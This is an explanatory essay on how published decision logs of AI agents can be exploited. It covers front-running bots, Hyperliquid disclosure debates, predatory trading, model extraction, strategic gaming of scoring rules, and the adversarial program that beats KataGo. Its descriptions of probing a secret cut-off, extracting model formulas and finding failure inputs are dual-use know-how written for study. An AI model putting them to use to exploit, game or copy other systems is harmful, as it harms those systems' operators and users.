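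Ethereum also sometimes reveals transactions too early by accident. The network may discard a block after broadcasting it, usually because it arrived late. The transactions in it then have to wait for another block, and any that were private are now public. Bots attacked 2,875 transactions from discarded blocks. Of these, 793 had become public only through the discarded block, so some bots seem to read discarded blocks to find transactions to attack.

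### How the exposure moved on Solana

Solana has never had an official public mempool, but the company Jito ran a similar service until March 2024. Its software held transactions for up to 200 milliseconds before passing them to participating validators, and bots could read them during that time. Attacks exceeded 125,000 a day shortly before Jito closed the service, citing harm to users.

Validators on Solana produce more blocks when more people entrust tokens to them. The Solana Foundation therefore withdrew its support in June 2024 to punish validators it blamed for sandwich attacks. Marinade and JitoSOL, two services that pool people's tokens, did the same in February and October 2025. The table shows what Heimbach and colleagues found in each period. A suspicious validator is one whose blocks had more than 1.5 times their expected share of attacks.

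| Period | Attacks per day | Share in suspicious validators' blocks | Share placed immediately around the victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 to March 2024 | 9,000 | 50% | 54% |
| March to June 2024 | 28,000 | 7% | 87% |
| June 2024 to February 2025 | 46,000 | 16% | 84% |
| February to October 2025 | 26,000 | 9% | 18% |
| October 2025 to June 2026 | 20,000 | 2% | 1% |

The measures appear to have been effective against the validators. In the last period, only 2% of attacks were in suspicious validators' blocks, and most attacks spanned blocks from different validators. But there were still about 20,000 attacks a day.

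Victims were concentrated among users of a few trading apps. Axiom's users made up 41% of victims in the second quarter of 2025, and their share of victims was 14 to 21 times their share of trades, depending on the quarter. Counting only attacks with a single possible victim roughly halves that ratio. Heimbach and colleagues couldn't tell whether Axiom was leaking orders or its users simply traded more obscure tokens in small pools, where attacks are more profitable.

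Axiom had set a "don't front-run" flag on 98.5% of its users' transactions that were attacked after the flag launched in April 2025. The flag only stops a bot from getting ahead within a bundle of transactions submitted through Jito, and most of the attacks showed no sign of using Jito bundles. Similarly, a fund could keep its decision log private while the company that hosts its agent sees every order before it reaches the market.

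### The wallets that traded every two minutes

Most of these attacks required a leak, but one series on Base apparently didn't. In early 2025, three wallets repeated nearly the same trade more than 230 times. About every two minutes, one of them spent a similar amount of ether on a newly created token. A bot bought the token a block or two before the wallet did and sold it a block or two after.

In one cycle, the bot spent 0.000688 ETH on a token called ANNON. In the next block, a wallet spent 0.0758 ETH on it, more than a hundred times as much, which pushed up the price. Two blocks later, the bot sold its tokens for 0.000726 ETH, a gain of 5.5%. It then spent that ether on a token called GROK3 AI before the wallet bought the same token.

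The bot could have worked out which token was next from public events. In nearly every cycle, the same account sent money to a new token creator, who created a token and put it in a pool, and then the wallets bought it. Heimbach and colleagues traced the creators' and buyers' money to the same source, so a single automated operation seems to have been both creating and buying the tokens. They found no financial link between this operation and the bot.

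The evidence that the bot was predicting the trades is indirect but fairly good. All its attacks spanned several blocks, whereas a bot that can see a waiting transaction usually trades right next to it. The bot made money on only 51% of its attempts, while another bot on Base, active during a known software leak of waiting transactions in August 2023, succeeded 99% of the time.

This case comes closest to proving that public history alone can expose an automated strategy to attack. But the bot's gross profit was only about $206, and its victim traded in a far more regular pattern than most traders do.

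About fourteen months later, wallets funded from the same source were still being used to launch tokens in much the same way, and two related bots attacked 481 purchases by ten of these wallets. These later attacks are weaker evidence that the bots were predicting purchases. The bots matched their victims' fees even when the fees were unusual, so they may have been able to see some of the transactions in advance.

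An AI agent could easily develop a similar routine, especially if its software prompts it on a fixed schedule, as in Barton and colleagues' trading experiment. If the fund's agent rebalanced its portfolio every Friday at three o'clock, rivals could find the pattern even in a log that contained only completed trades.

Publishing the log three months late would hide this week's sale, but rivals could still learn the Friday routine and use it for as long as the fund kept it up. To prevent this, the fund would have to vary the timing and size of its trades, which Heimbach and colleagues say is often impractical to do consistently.

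### The remedies and whom they require people to trust

The simplest protection is private routing, in which a trader sends transactions directly to builders. The trader then has to trust the builders, who can read the transactions. Heimbach and colleagues found no Ethereum builder whose blocks had a clear excess of attacks on private transactions, so that trust seems to have been mostly justified so far.

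Many victims start using private routing. In *Sandwiched and Silent*, Mancino and Rezzoli (2025) followed 36,205 Ethereum addresses after their first recorded sandwich attack. Within 60 days, 37% had used private routing for the first time, or about 40% of those still active. The figure rose to 54% among addresses attacked seven times.

This looks like victims learning from experience, but private routing was also becoming more popular. Its share of all Ethereum transactions rose from 32% to 50% during the four-month study, so some victims would probably have switched anyway. Victims who switched had also lost about as much as those who didn't.

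Mancino and Rezzoli also counted 2,932 attacks on private transactions in November and December 2024, about 65% of them by one bot. Heimbach and colleagues found far fewer, and attribute part of the difference to gaps in the public mempool archive, which made some public transactions look private.

Users of order-flow auctions must trust the auctioneer and every trader it admits. Some auctions share full transactions with approved traders, any of whom could misuse them. Bidders pay for the chance to trade just after the user, and the user is supposed to gain from that payment. Heimbach and colleagues ruled out any profitable trade of this kind for 62% of the victims they could test. Showing these transactions to bidders exposed the users without benefiting them. The auctions could have avoided this by withholding trades in tokens with no other active pool.

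Tron tries to prevent front-running by executing transactions in the order they arrive. Its mempool is public, though, so a bot with faster connections can see an order and get its own transaction to the block producer first. According to Tron, the rule blocks about 98% of front-running, but each of the twelve bots there made money on most of its attempts.

Batch auctions remove the advantage of being first by collecting orders for a short time and executing them all at one price. If the bot's purchase and sale were in the same batch as the fund's purchase, the bot would buy and sell at the same price and gain nothing. The economists Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim proposed frequent batch auctions for stock exchanges in 2015. Traders still have to trust whoever runs the auction not to leave out orders or leak them before the batch closes.

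An encrypted mempool hides transactions until the network has fixed their order. Garimidi, Bonneau and Heimbach explain in *On the limits of encrypted mempools* that the hard part is deciding who decrypts them. If users decrypt their own transactions, a bot can submit several and decrypt only those that turn out to be profitable. A bank that could choose which of its commitments to open would have a similar advantage.

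Most designs therefore give the key to someone else, often a committee that shares it. A certain number of members, such as two thirds, must cooperate to decrypt anything. If enough members secretly decrypt early and sell what they learn, they leave no public evidence. *When One Leak Pays Forever* (2026) adds that the damage depends on how long the key lasts. A leaked long-lived key exposes every later batch as well as the current one. Other designs replace the committee with trusted hardware, or with a puzzle that takes a fixed amount of computing to solve. Users then have to trust the hardware, or hope that nobody can solve the puzzle early.

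A bot may also be able to guess what an encrypted transaction contains from its time, size, sender and fee, particularly if it can link the sender to earlier trades. The user's wallet app may see the order before encrypting it, so encryption would not help if the leaks on Solana come from apps. An encrypted mempool would not have made the wallets on Base any less predictable, because the bot didn't need to see their next trade.

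*SoK* (Passerat-Palmbach, 2026), a survey of these systems, reports that newer designs have fixed several practical problems, such as how much committee members have to communicate. Ethereum's developers are discussing two draft proposals, EIP-8105 and EIP-8184. A commenter in the thread *Encrypt The Mempool!* worries that users will go back to private routing if encryption gives them worse prices.

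### Decisions that aren't trades

Nobody can use a sandwich attack on Ana's loan refusal. An attacker would have to learn about the refusal before it took effect and buy something that it would make more expensive. But her entry reaches the log after the bank has decided, and there is nothing an attacker could buy to profit from the refusal.

Some other decisions are more exposed. If a city's AI system chose a route for a new road and the log published the choice immediately, speculators could buy the land before the city did. If a food safety agency published next week's inspections, restaurants would clean their kitchens before the inspectors arrived. The city and the agency could each wait to publish until they had acted. This would reduce accountability only a little, since people could still check the decisions afterwards. The fund could likewise publish an order after it finished selling,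 if it was only concerned about front-running of that order.

Delaying publication doesn't solve the problem when decisions follow a routine. A restaurant that knows from two years of entries that inspectors come every 90 days can clean up on day 89. The agency would have to schedule some inspections at random, just as the fund would have to vary its trades.

Designers should also consider who sees a decision before it enters the log. A regulator with a live feed of the fund's orders would be in much the same position as an Ethereum builder. The overnight delay in the US audit trail makes its data much less useful to a corrupt official who wants to trade ahead of brokers' orders.

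The profits carry over much less well. Almost all of the $346 million came from attacks that seem to have depended on seeing or guessing a transaction before it executed. The one bot that clearly seems to have relied on transaction history made $206. Two later bots on Base may have partly relied on it, and all three together made less than $1,200. However, the search covered only sandwich attacks, so it would have missed, for example, someone who copied a successful trader or used past trades to predict what that trader would do over the next month.

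It is also unusually easy to exploit people on blockchains. Bots can act anonymously, and *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (Algithami, 2026) stresses that nobody can reverse a completed transaction. By contrast, a bank tricked into approving a loan would usually know who had tricked it and could go to court to get its money back.

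## Whether showing one's trades helps or hurts the trader

Some large investors deliberately announce their orders, even though openness can expose traders to sandwich attacks. Economists have good explanations for why announcing orders can save these investors money and why it can be ruinous.

### Sunshine and predators

Anat Admati and Paul Pfleiderer made the case for announcing trades in advance in *Sunshine Trading and Financial Market Equilibrium* (1991). Suppose the fund's agent wants to sell 40,000 shares that trade at $100. Potential buyers have to worry that the agent knows something they don't. If half of all sellers of that size know of bad news that will take $2 off the price, and buyers can't tell which half, they will pay only about $99. The fund then loses $40,000 even if its agent knows of no bad news. If the agent can show that it is selling only to rebalance the fund's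 portfolio, buyers can pay the full price.

Announcing a large order also gives buyers time to arrive. If following a market takes effort or money, more traders will do it when they know the order is coming. Sellers who don't announce may get worse prices, because buyers have more reason to suspect them of hiding bad news. A seller with bad news could make the same announcement, but would then have to sell slowly and in public, and the news might come out before the sale is finished.

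Markus Brunnermeier and Lasse Heje Pedersen describe the danger in *Predatory Trading* (2005). Suppose the fund must sell its 40,000 shares to repay a loan by tonight, and every 10,000 shares sold pushes the price down by $1. If nobody else knows, the fund sells at prices falling from $100 to $96, or $98 on average. A rival who does know can sell 20,000 shares first. The fund then sells from $98 down to $94 and gets $96 on average. The rival, who sold at an average of $99, buys back at an average of $95 and makes $80,000, which is exactly how much less the fund receives. In the paper's own model, the rival sells alongside the fund rather than first, but profits for the same reason.

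This works like a sandwich attack, except that the rival doesn't need to control the order of transactions and can take days. A slippage limit doesn't help, because the fund can't refuse to sell. A rival can even cause the crisis by selling until the price is so low that the lender demands repayment.

Torsten Schöneborn and Alexander Schied (2009) showed that both theories can be right. Traders who learn of a forced sale may prey on the seller or buy from it, depending on how many of them there are and how easily the market absorbs large trades.

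The theories therefore predict different results for different AI agents with public orders. An agent that rebalances on a schedule and owes nobody money should pay less to trade. One that trades on a signal from its model should pay more, since others will react before it has finished. One that trades with borrowed money is in danger whenever its losses grow. An agent might also be better than a person at proving that it isn't trading on private information. It could publish a cryptographic commitment to its rebalancing rule in January and reveal the rule in March, which would show that its March sale followed from the rule.

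### The dispute over Hyperliquid

The blockchain-based exchange Hyperliquid, launched in 2023 (Fortune, 2026), is the best place to test whether showing one's trades helps or hurts the trader. It specialises in perpetual futures, contracts that follow the price of an asset such as bitcoin and never expire. Traders put down a deposit and can take positions many times larger. If losses use up too much of the deposit, the exchange closes, or liquidates, the position. Hyperliquid Labs (2025) told the CFTC that anyone can check every order, cancellation, trade and liquidation on its blockchain. The public can also see the price at which each account would be liquidated.

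Yan thinks this openness gets traders better prices, an argument close to Admati and Pfleiderer's. As Blockworks' *To take on Hyperliquid, Omni bets on privacy* summarises it, market makers, the firms that stand ready to buy and sell, can see which traders are harmless and offer them better prices, even on very large orders. Edward Yu, who co-founded a competing venue that hides everything, replied that this helps only traders without an edge. A trader with an edge wants "to move in stealth", because others will otherwise copy the trade or withdraw their offers.

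In June 2025, Changpeng Zhao, the founder of the exchange Binance, called for someone to build an exchange that hides orders and positions. A few days earlier, the exchange Hyperliquid had liquidated about $100 million of bitcoin positions held by a trader known as James Wynn. In DL News' *Why CZ says the time has come to hide trades*, Zhao warns that people who can see the price at which a trader would be liquidated "could try to push the market to liquidate you". FinanceFeeds' *Binance's CZ Proposes Dark Pool DEX After $100M Loss* reports claims that traders had coordinated against Wynn.

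Wynn is a poor example, though. Wynn had been posting the positions on social media, so a hidden exchange wouldn't have kept them secret. According to Hyperliquid Labs, the price that triggers liquidations also draws on other exchanges, so attackers would have had to move the price of bitcoin in much bigger markets.

Moving the price of an obscure token is much cheaper. In March 2025 Hyperliquid's vault, which holds its users' pooled money, took over a large bet against a token called JELLY from a trader whose position had failed. Others could see the bet and bought the token, which multiplied its price within hours and left the vault with a paper loss of more than $10 million. Hyperliquid's validators then voted to delist the token and closed the positions at a price that spared the vault, a rescue most traders couldn't count on.

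Yan and Changpeng Zhao are mostly talking about different traders. Yan's argument is about traders whose orders contain no secret information, while Changpeng Zhao's is about traders whom the exchange can force to sell.

### What announced orders cost

A Hyperliquid trader can hand a large order to the exchange, which splits it into pieces and executes one every 30 seconds for between five minutes and 24 hours. The order's direction, size and duration become public a second or two before the first piece trades. Other traders split their large orders themselves and announce nothing. *Trading in the Sunshine or in the Shade* (Barone and Lillo, 2026) compares 465,000 announced orders with 4.3 million unannounced ones across 199 markets between July 2025 and March 2026.

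They had to reconstruct the unannounced orders, so they counted a series of at least ten trades as one order if the same account kept trading in the same direction and market, with pauses of less than 30 minutes. They then compared orders that made up a similar share of trading and lasted a similar time.

Announced orders moved the price about 10 basis points (0.1%) less by the time they finished. Part of an order's effect on the price fades after the order ends, and the part that remains suggests how much traders learned from the order. This lasting effect was about 5 basis points smaller for announced orders. On a million-dollar order, 10 basis points is $1,000, but the actual saving is probably smaller because most of the pieces trade before the price has moved fully.

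Other traders mostly avoided competing with announced orders. While an announced order was running, their share of trading in the same direction fell by 1.4 percentage points, and about a tenth fewer large unannounced orders started on that side. About $4,200 more was also available near the current price for the announced order to trade against. The price moved by less than a tenth of a basis point before the first piece of the order executed, so Barone and Lillo found little to no evidence of front-running.

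They also looked for the harm that Admati and Pfleiderer expected for traders who stay silent, but detected none. That isn't surprising, because announced orders made up only 3.8% of the volume. Even if announcing shifted costs onto everyone else, the effect would be around 0.4 basis points.

The overall saving from announcing orders varies widely. Among orders that finished while less than 0.3% of a day's volume traded, unannounced orders typically moved the price five times as much as announced ones. Among those that took more than 3% of a day's volume to finish, the two moved the price by nearly the same amount. For orders that lasted over 23 minutes and made up more than 12% of trading, announced orders moved the price slightly more on a simple average, by 20.7 basis points compared with 19.8 for unannounced ones. A fund that spends a whole day selling a big position in a quiet market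 should expect little benefit from announcing its order.

The average gap also depends heavily on a few hundred very busy accounts. The gap is 11.9 basis points for the busiest 1% of accounts. For the rest, it is only 2.2 basis points if each order counts equally, or 6.2 if each account does.

### Comparing each trader with itself

Perhaps careful savers announce their trades and aggressive speculators hide theirs, and the gap exists only because speculators know more. To test this, Barone and Lillo grouped linked accounts into 48,398 traders, 7,174 of whom had used both methods. They gave each trader its own baseline, which let them compare announced and unannounced orders from the same trader. The gap during execution was still about 10 basis points, and the lasting gap grew from about 5 to about 7.

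So differences between traders don't fully explain the result. But the same trader may announce routine orders and hide those based on better information. If so, part of the gap comes from what the trader knew, and announcing the better-informed orders wouldn't have saved money. Traders do seem to be selective, since doubling the size of an order makes the same trader about six percentage points less likely to announce it.

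Barone and Lillo stress that their evidence is about voluntary announcements. If a law made the fund's agent publish every order in advance, the announced orders would include the clever ones, and buyers could no longer assume that an announced order is harmless.

The study also provides little evidence about predatory trading. Brunnermeier and Pedersen's theory is about traders who are forced to trade, but few people would announce an order when they are desperate, and the study's unannounced group includes Hyperliquid's forced liquidations.

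### What others learn from knowing who trades

Hyperliquid attaches an account's address to each order, so other traders can study the account's history even if its owner never announces anything. *Public Trader Identity* (Zhai, 2026) measures what that history is worth to them. The data cover the exchange's ten busiest markets for most of July 2026 and include 14.3 million orders from 147,113 accounts. The main tests use bitcoin and two other large cryptocurrencies.

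Zhai looked at orders that trade immediately at a price someone else is offering, and measured how far the price moved in the trader's favour over the next ten seconds. Zhai scored each of the 2,314 accounts with at least 100 such orders by its average over 1 to 10 July, then checked whether the accounts that scored well did so again from 11 to 20 July.

Accounts that ranked high in the first period often ranked high in the second. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.52, where 1 would mean an identical order and 0 no relation. After trades by the top tenth of accounts, the price moved 2.56 basis points in their favour in the first period and 2.20 in the second. For the bottom 80%, the move in the second period was never above 0.6 basis points. Trades from announced orders looked like those of the bottom 80%, which fits Barone and Lillo's conclusion that announced orders carry little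 information.

Zhai next tested whether watching the top 231 accounts helps predict prices. One model used prices, offers and trades without names, and another also used those accounts' activity. On the last week of data, the anonymous model explained 10.88% of the variation in prices one second ahead, and the model with identities explained 12.31%, a relative improvement of 13.2%. With a more flexible model, the improvement from adding identities was 6.0%.

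To test whether large, active accounts are informative just because they trade so much, Zhai repeated the exercise with 200 groups of similarly active accounts that had scored lower. The high-scoring group added 1.6 times as much predictive power as the best of these groups. The improvement fell from 18.7% for forecasts a fifth of a second ahead to 3.0% for forecasts 30 seconds ahead.

A market maker could use this to offer worse prices whenever the top accounts are active. Zhai doesn't test whether anyone does, or whether the forecasts would make money after fees and delays. The top accounts kept most of their advantage even though everyone could see their records, which counts against Yu's claim that an edge disappears once others can watch it. They might still have earned more in secret.

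They could try to escape their reputation by opening new accounts, but on Hyperliquid they would lose any fee discount earned through recent trading volume. Escape would be harder still for an AI agent with a permanent public identity, like the identities in Ethereum's agent registries.

Public histories are much worse at showing which traders are about to collapse. *The Limits of Behavioral Early Warning for Copy-Trading Blow-Ups* (Peng, 2026) examined 2,477 Hyperliquid accounts that had lost most of their value for warning signs such as growing debt or abandoned safety limits. Trading behaviour deteriorated before the losses began in only 9% of cases, and 69% showed no gradual warning. Predatory traders on Hyperliquid don't need these signs, though, because positions and their liquidation prices are already public.

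### What securities law publishes, and how late

Most markets reveal much less than Hyperliquid, and reveal it later. These are the main rules as of 2026, excluding records that only regulators see.

| Rule | What the public sees | When |
|---|---|---|
| US Form 13F | US-listed shares and some options held by managers with at least $100 million of them | Within 45 days of the end of each quarter |
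| US fund portfolios (Form N-PORT) | Each fund's full holdings at the end of its quarter | After 60 days |
| EU short positions | Named bets against a company worth at least 0.5% of its shares | The next trading day |
| US short positions (Form SHO) | Anonymous totals for each share | About a month after each month ends, but not before 2028 |
| US corporate bond trades | Price, and size up to a cap | Soon after the trade, with the exact size of large trades after six months |
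| EU corporate bond trades | Price and size | Up to four weeks later for the largest trades |

In 2024 the SEC decided to publish funds' holdings for every month instead of every third month, but it has postponed the change until at least November 2027. It adopted the short-position rule in 2023, and in 2025 a court told it to reconsider the rule's costs.

A 13F filing shows positions on one day, not the trades that led to them. When the filing becomes public, a purchase made on the last day of the quarter is 45 days old, and one made on the first day is about 135 days old.

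Even delayed disclosures can come early enough for others to profit from copying a patient investor. Gerald Martin and John Puthenpurackal (2008) considered a hypothetical investor who bought whatever Warren Buffett's company, Berkshire Hathaway, had bought, at the start of the month after each disclosure. From 1976 to 2006, this investor would have beaten the S&P 500, the main index of large US companies, by 10.75 percentage points a year.

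Investors who copy Berkshire's trades push up the share price, which helps Berkshire if it has finished buying but makes it pay more if it is still buying. The SEC can therefore let managers temporarily leave a position out of their filings. Berkshire used this to build a $6.7 billion stake in the insurer Chubb before revealing it in May 2024. *Uncovering Hedge Fund Skill from the Portfolio Holdings They Hide* (Agarwal et al., 2013) found that such hidden positions did unusually well for up to a year and took longer than others to build. Managers therefore seem to ask for secrecy when they are still buying into a promising investment.

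The best test for ordinary investment funds came in 2004, when the SEC began requiring them to publish their holdings four times a year instead of twice. Some funds were already publishing quarterly, which allows a comparison. Sitikantha Parida and Terence Teo (2018) found that, before the change, successful funds that published twice a year earned 0.17 to 0.20 percentage points a month more than those that published quarterly. After the change, the performance of the funds that had published twice a year fell, especially if they held assets that are hard to sell.

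That is over two percentage points a year, a large amount for a fund. But the figure applies only to successful funds, and funds that chose to publish less often may have differed in other ways. Investors in general also gained from disclosure, because it made some shares easier to trade. In a separate study of the 2004 change, Agarwal and colleagues (2015) found this effect in shares held heavily by funds, and found that the best-informed funds performed worse. One would expect both results from Admati and Pfleiderer's theory.

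### Forced and predictable trades

Funds also have to sell when customers withdraw money, and outsiders can combine published holdings with withdrawals to guess what they will sell. In *Are Mutual Funds Sitting Ducks?* (2013), Sophie Shive and Hayong Yun found that some hedge funds trade ahead of these sales. The cost to the typical victim was modest. A fund whose trades others anticipated one standard deviation better than average earned 0.07 to 0.15 percentage points less a year.

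A forced sale hurts the seller more when rivals know about it as it happens. Andrea Barbon and colleagues (2019) studied funds that had to sell large parts of their portfolios. They found that other clients of the funds' brokers tended to sell at the same time and buy back later, apparently because the brokers had tipped them off. Those clients made about 0.25% in ten days, and the distressed fund's selling costs rose by 40%. This is the strongest evidence for Brunnermeier and Pedersen's theory of predatory trading, but it comes from a leak to a few people. If everyone had known about the sales, more traders might have competed to buy.

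Predictable trades have mixed results when the trader isn't forced to hurry. Funds that track a share index usually buy a company's shares when it joins the index, on a date everyone knows. Antti Petajisto (2011) estimated that traders who buy first cost investors in S&P 500 funds at least 0.21 to 0.28% a year, and investors in funds tracking smaller companies 0.38 to 0.77%. By contrast, Hendrik Bessembinder and colleagues (2016) found that trading conditions were better on the published dates when a large oil fund replaces its expiring contracts each month. This difference is roughly what Schöneborn and Schied would predict, because oil futures are easier to trade in huge amounts than a small company's shares.

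Bond rules try to deal with this by hiding the size of trades. When the fund sells $50 million of bonds to a dealer, the dealer needs days to find buyers. If the amount were public, others could undercut the dealer during that time, so the dealer would pay the fund less. But publishing prices seems to help customers. When US bond trades started to become public in 2002, trading costs for insurers fell by about half for the bonds covered, according to Bessembinder, William Maxwell and Kumar Venkataraman (2006). Paul Asquith, Thomas Covert and Parag Pathak (2013) found, however, that trading fell by 41% in the last group of bonds covered, which were mostly risky. Publishing the trades made these bonds' prices more consistent but apparently made dealers less willing to trade them.

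Short sellers, who bet against a share, have the most to fear from showing their trades, because their losses grow as the price rises and they may have to buy the share back at any price. In a 2021 paper, Stephan Jank, Christoph Roling and Esad Smajlbegovic found in German data that short sellers were stopping just below 0.5% of a company's shares, the level at which EU rules would make their names public.

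The hedge fund Melvin Capital had bet against the video game retailer GameStop since 2014. Its 13F filings listed options that would pay off if GameStop's price fell, though not the shares it had sold short. Reddit users noticed, and in January 2021 a wave of small investors bought the stock and drove its price up more than fifteenfold. Melvin lost 53% that month. The filing gave the Reddit users a named opponent, but many people bought for other reasons, and the stock was already a famous target of short sellers.

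### How long a delay has to be

The disclosure was at least 45 days old, but it could still hurt Melvin because the fund hadn't closed the position. The other cases suggest how long different kinds of information stay useful.

| What outsiders could learn | How long it was useful | Would a 45-day delay have protected the trader? |
|---|---|---|
| What well-informed Hyperliquid accounts are doing now | Mostly under 30 seconds | Yes |
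| That a fund is selling under pressure | About ten days | Yes, if it had finished selling |
| Hedge funds' confidential positions | Up to a year | No |
| Melvin's bet against GameStop | More than six years | No |

The three-month delay that the fund might accept for its agent's trades would cover the cases in the first two rows. It would also hide a harmless sale that the fund might have made more cheaply by announcing it. A better rule would let the agent publish such orders early, and would otherwise start the three months when the agent closes the position rather than when it makes the decision. The rule would also need a maximum delay, perhaps two years, or the fund could keep a position open to avoid ever publishing the trade.

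No delay in publishing trades can fully protect a fund that borrows. If rivals spot an unleveraged fund selling, it can stop and wait, so it risks only a worse price. A fund with loans can lose everything, as Wynn nearly did. A public log that shows the fund's trades but not its debts or liquidation price would remove much of the danger. The debts could still be visible to supervisors, who need to know if a hundred AI agents have all borrowed to make the same bet.

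## Learning to game or copy an AI system from its published decisions

Rivals who follow the fund's trades mostly want to know what it will buy or sell next. People who study the bank's loan decisions may have other aims. An applicant could change what the bank sees in order to get a loan. A fraudster could look for odd applications that the bank's model wrongly approves. A competitor could train its own model on the bank's decisions and save itself years of collecting data.

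The applicant needs only a rough idea of what the bank rewards, and the fraudster needs one mistake that will work again. The competitor needs thousands of ordinary decisions with their inputs. Removing the bank's worst errors from the log would therefore hinder the fraudster but have little effect on the competitor.

### How quickly a secret cut-off leaks

Suppose a lender gives every applicant a score between 0 and 1 and approves everyone above a secret cut-off. It publishes 1,000 scores, spread uniformly over the range, with their outcomes. The cut-off must lie between the highest refused score and the lowest approved one. Neighbouring scores are about 0.001 apart on average, but the cut-off is more likely to fall in a wide gap than in a narrow one, so the gap around it averages about 0.002, or roughly 2/n for a log with n entries.

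Someone who can choose what to submit finds the cut-off much faster than someone who only reads the log. They start with an application that scores 0.5. If the lender approves it, the cut-off is below 0.5, so they try 0.25 next, and so on. Each test halves the range that could contain the cut-off, so after k tests its width is 1/2<sup>k</sup>. Ten tests narrow it to about 0.001. A reader would need about 2,000 log entries to match ten tests and about two million to match twenty.

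Hiding the log therefore achieves little if people can easily test the system themselves. Testing a loan system is usually hard because applicants can't set their own scores and a bank will notice someone who applies ten times with ten different incomes.

Real scores combine many features. Suppose the score is a constant plus a weighted sum of ten features, such as income and debts. If the log shows the features and the exact score, 11 sufficiently varied entries are enough to calculate the formula, because each entry gives one equation and there are 11 unknowns. Florian Tramèr and colleagues (2016) used this kind of calculation to copy models from online services that returned exact confidence scores.

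If the lender withholds the scores, each entry shows only whether an applicant passed. As a rule of thumb, a copy of its model trained on n such entries with d features reaches a different decision from the lender's for roughly d/n of new applicants, or 1% for ten features and 1,000 entries. If the lender withholds the features too, a reader learns little more than the refusal rate, but this can still help them estimate the cut-off. For example, if the lender refused 600 of 1,000 people and the reader knows that scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the cut-off is probably within about 0.03 of 0.6.

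Noise makes testing harder. Suppose a loan officer overrules the model at random in one case out of ten. A single misleading answer can then send all the later tests in the wrong direction. But someone who repeats each test five times and goes with the majority will get all ten steps right about 92% of the time, using 50 applications. Someone reading the published log can still locate the cut-off to within a few thousandths, because the correct entries outnumber the wrong ones. Random errors are a bad defence anyway, since they give one applicant in ten the wrong answer.

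### Rules that expect people to game them

Knowing the cut-off is useful only to people who can change their score. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models this as a game between a Jury, which publishes a rule for accepting people, and a Contestant, who can then spend money or effort to change their data. In one example, a school learns that children from homes with many books do well, and uses the number of books to choose pupils. Parents find out and fill their attics with unread books. The Jury wants to judge people by their original data, so it has to predict how they will change it.

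Suppose the bank knows that people who score 600 or more usually repay, and that a loan is worth enough to applicants that they will use some trick to add up to 40 points to their scores. If the bank publishes a cut-off of 600, people who really score 560 will get loans. If it publishes 640 instead, everyone who really scores 600 or more can reach it and nobody else can, so the bank's decisions are as accurate as if nobody had cheated.

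But everyone who really scores between 600 and 639 now has to use the trick to get a loan. If Ana scores 615 and has never heard of it, the bank refuses her even though she would repay. Lily Hu, Nicole Immorlica and Jennifer Wortman Vaughan (2019) showed that rules like this can wrongly reject people from groups who find it harder to change their data. If some people are going to find out how the rule works anyway, that is a reason to tell everyone.

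Raising the cutoff is easy with one score, but finding the best rule can be very hard when people can change many things at different costs. Hardt and colleagues found an efficient method for a broad class of simple costs and proved that the general problem is NP-hard, so no known method is always fast. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that even finding a rule that no small adjustment would improve is probably too hard in general. A bank could still benefit from accounting for gaming. In tests on spam reviews from a Brazilian social network, a little gaming was enough for Hardt and colleagues' method to beat a standard classifier, even when their estimate of the spammers' costs was wrong.

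Another approach is to rely less on data that people can fake. Suppose the bank keeps retraining its model on applicants who are gaming it, and settles on a weight of 0.7 for some behaviour. Alex Frankel and Navin Kartik show in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (2019) that the bank would do better with a lower weight, say 0.6. People would then have less reason to fake the behaviour, so it would become more informative, and fresh data might suggest a weight of 0.75. The bank should still keep the lower weight, because raising it would give people more reason to fake the behaviour again.

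### The experiment in Kenya

In *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025) tested these ideas on 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi. Many lenders in Kenya use apps that decide how much to lend based on how people use their phones. The researchers built a similar app, but regulations stopped them from making loans, so they paid participants small rewards instead.

For the first few months, the app offered some people money to change one randomly chosen behaviour. For example, it might offer a few shillings for each text they sent. This showed how easy each behaviour was to fake. The number of texts people sent responded 49 times as strongly to payment as the number of people they called during working hours. The most skilled tenth of participants found it at least twice as easy to change their behaviour as the least skilled tenth.

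The app then offered people up to 1,000 shillings (about $10) if their phone use made them look like, for example, high earners. The researchers randomly chose between an ordinary rule, which ignored gaming, and a robust rule, which used the earlier results to predict gaming. They also randomly chose whether to reveal the rule. When predicting income, the ordinary rule rewarded making calls and receiving texts and penalised sending texts. The robust rule cut the penalty for sending texts by almost three quarters and replaced incoming texts with evening texts, which were harder to fake.

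People who saw the rule got a plain formula and a calculator. An example formula in the online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (2026) starts at 200 shillings, adds 5 for every ten calls made, and subtracts 1 for every ten texts sent and another 1 for every ten evening texts.

The table shows the typical difference between what the app paid people and what it should have paid them, averaged over all the characteristics it tried to predict.

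| Rule | Error when secret | Error when disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | $3.78 | $4.64 |
| Robust | $3.71 | $4.13 |

Disclosing the ordinary rule increased its error by 23%. If a lender switched from a secret ordinary rule to a disclosed robust one, its error would increase by only 9.3%. The robust rule's advantage under disclosure was statistically significant across all the characteristics together, but not for income alone.

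These figures don't apply directly to a bank. Phone use barely predicted income or intelligence, so the rules were already poor, and each used at most three behaviours. The experiment also revealed the formula, which a log of decisions would not do. People who knew only what the app was trying to guess usually changed their behaviour in the wrong direction. Readers of a log would probably do better than these people but worse than those with the formula and a calculator, at least until someone analysed the log and sold the results.

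Gaming can also be far more expensive outside an experiment. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020), in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, cite a study from Colombia, where local officials learned the formula that decided who qualified for welfare. The resulting manipulation was equivalent to 7% of the national health and social security budget.

Secrecy doesn't reliably prevent gaming. Björkegren and colleagues also describe a fraudster who used 30 SIM cards to study an African lender's secret rule for several months, took $30,000 in one day and vanished. Lenders often respond to gaming by retraining their models, but in simulations based on the Kenyan data, retraining worked for about four rounds and then started to make the rules worse.

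### Finding inputs that make a system fail

The best program at the board game Go is far better than any human, but people who know its weaknesses can beat it. Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an attacking program against KataGo, a free Go program. The attacker learned to build a trap that KataGo fails to detect, and won more than 97% of its games against a superhuman version. The attacker is otherwise weak enough that amateurs can beat it. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the team, learned the trap from its games and then won 14 of 15 games against KataGo without a computer's help.

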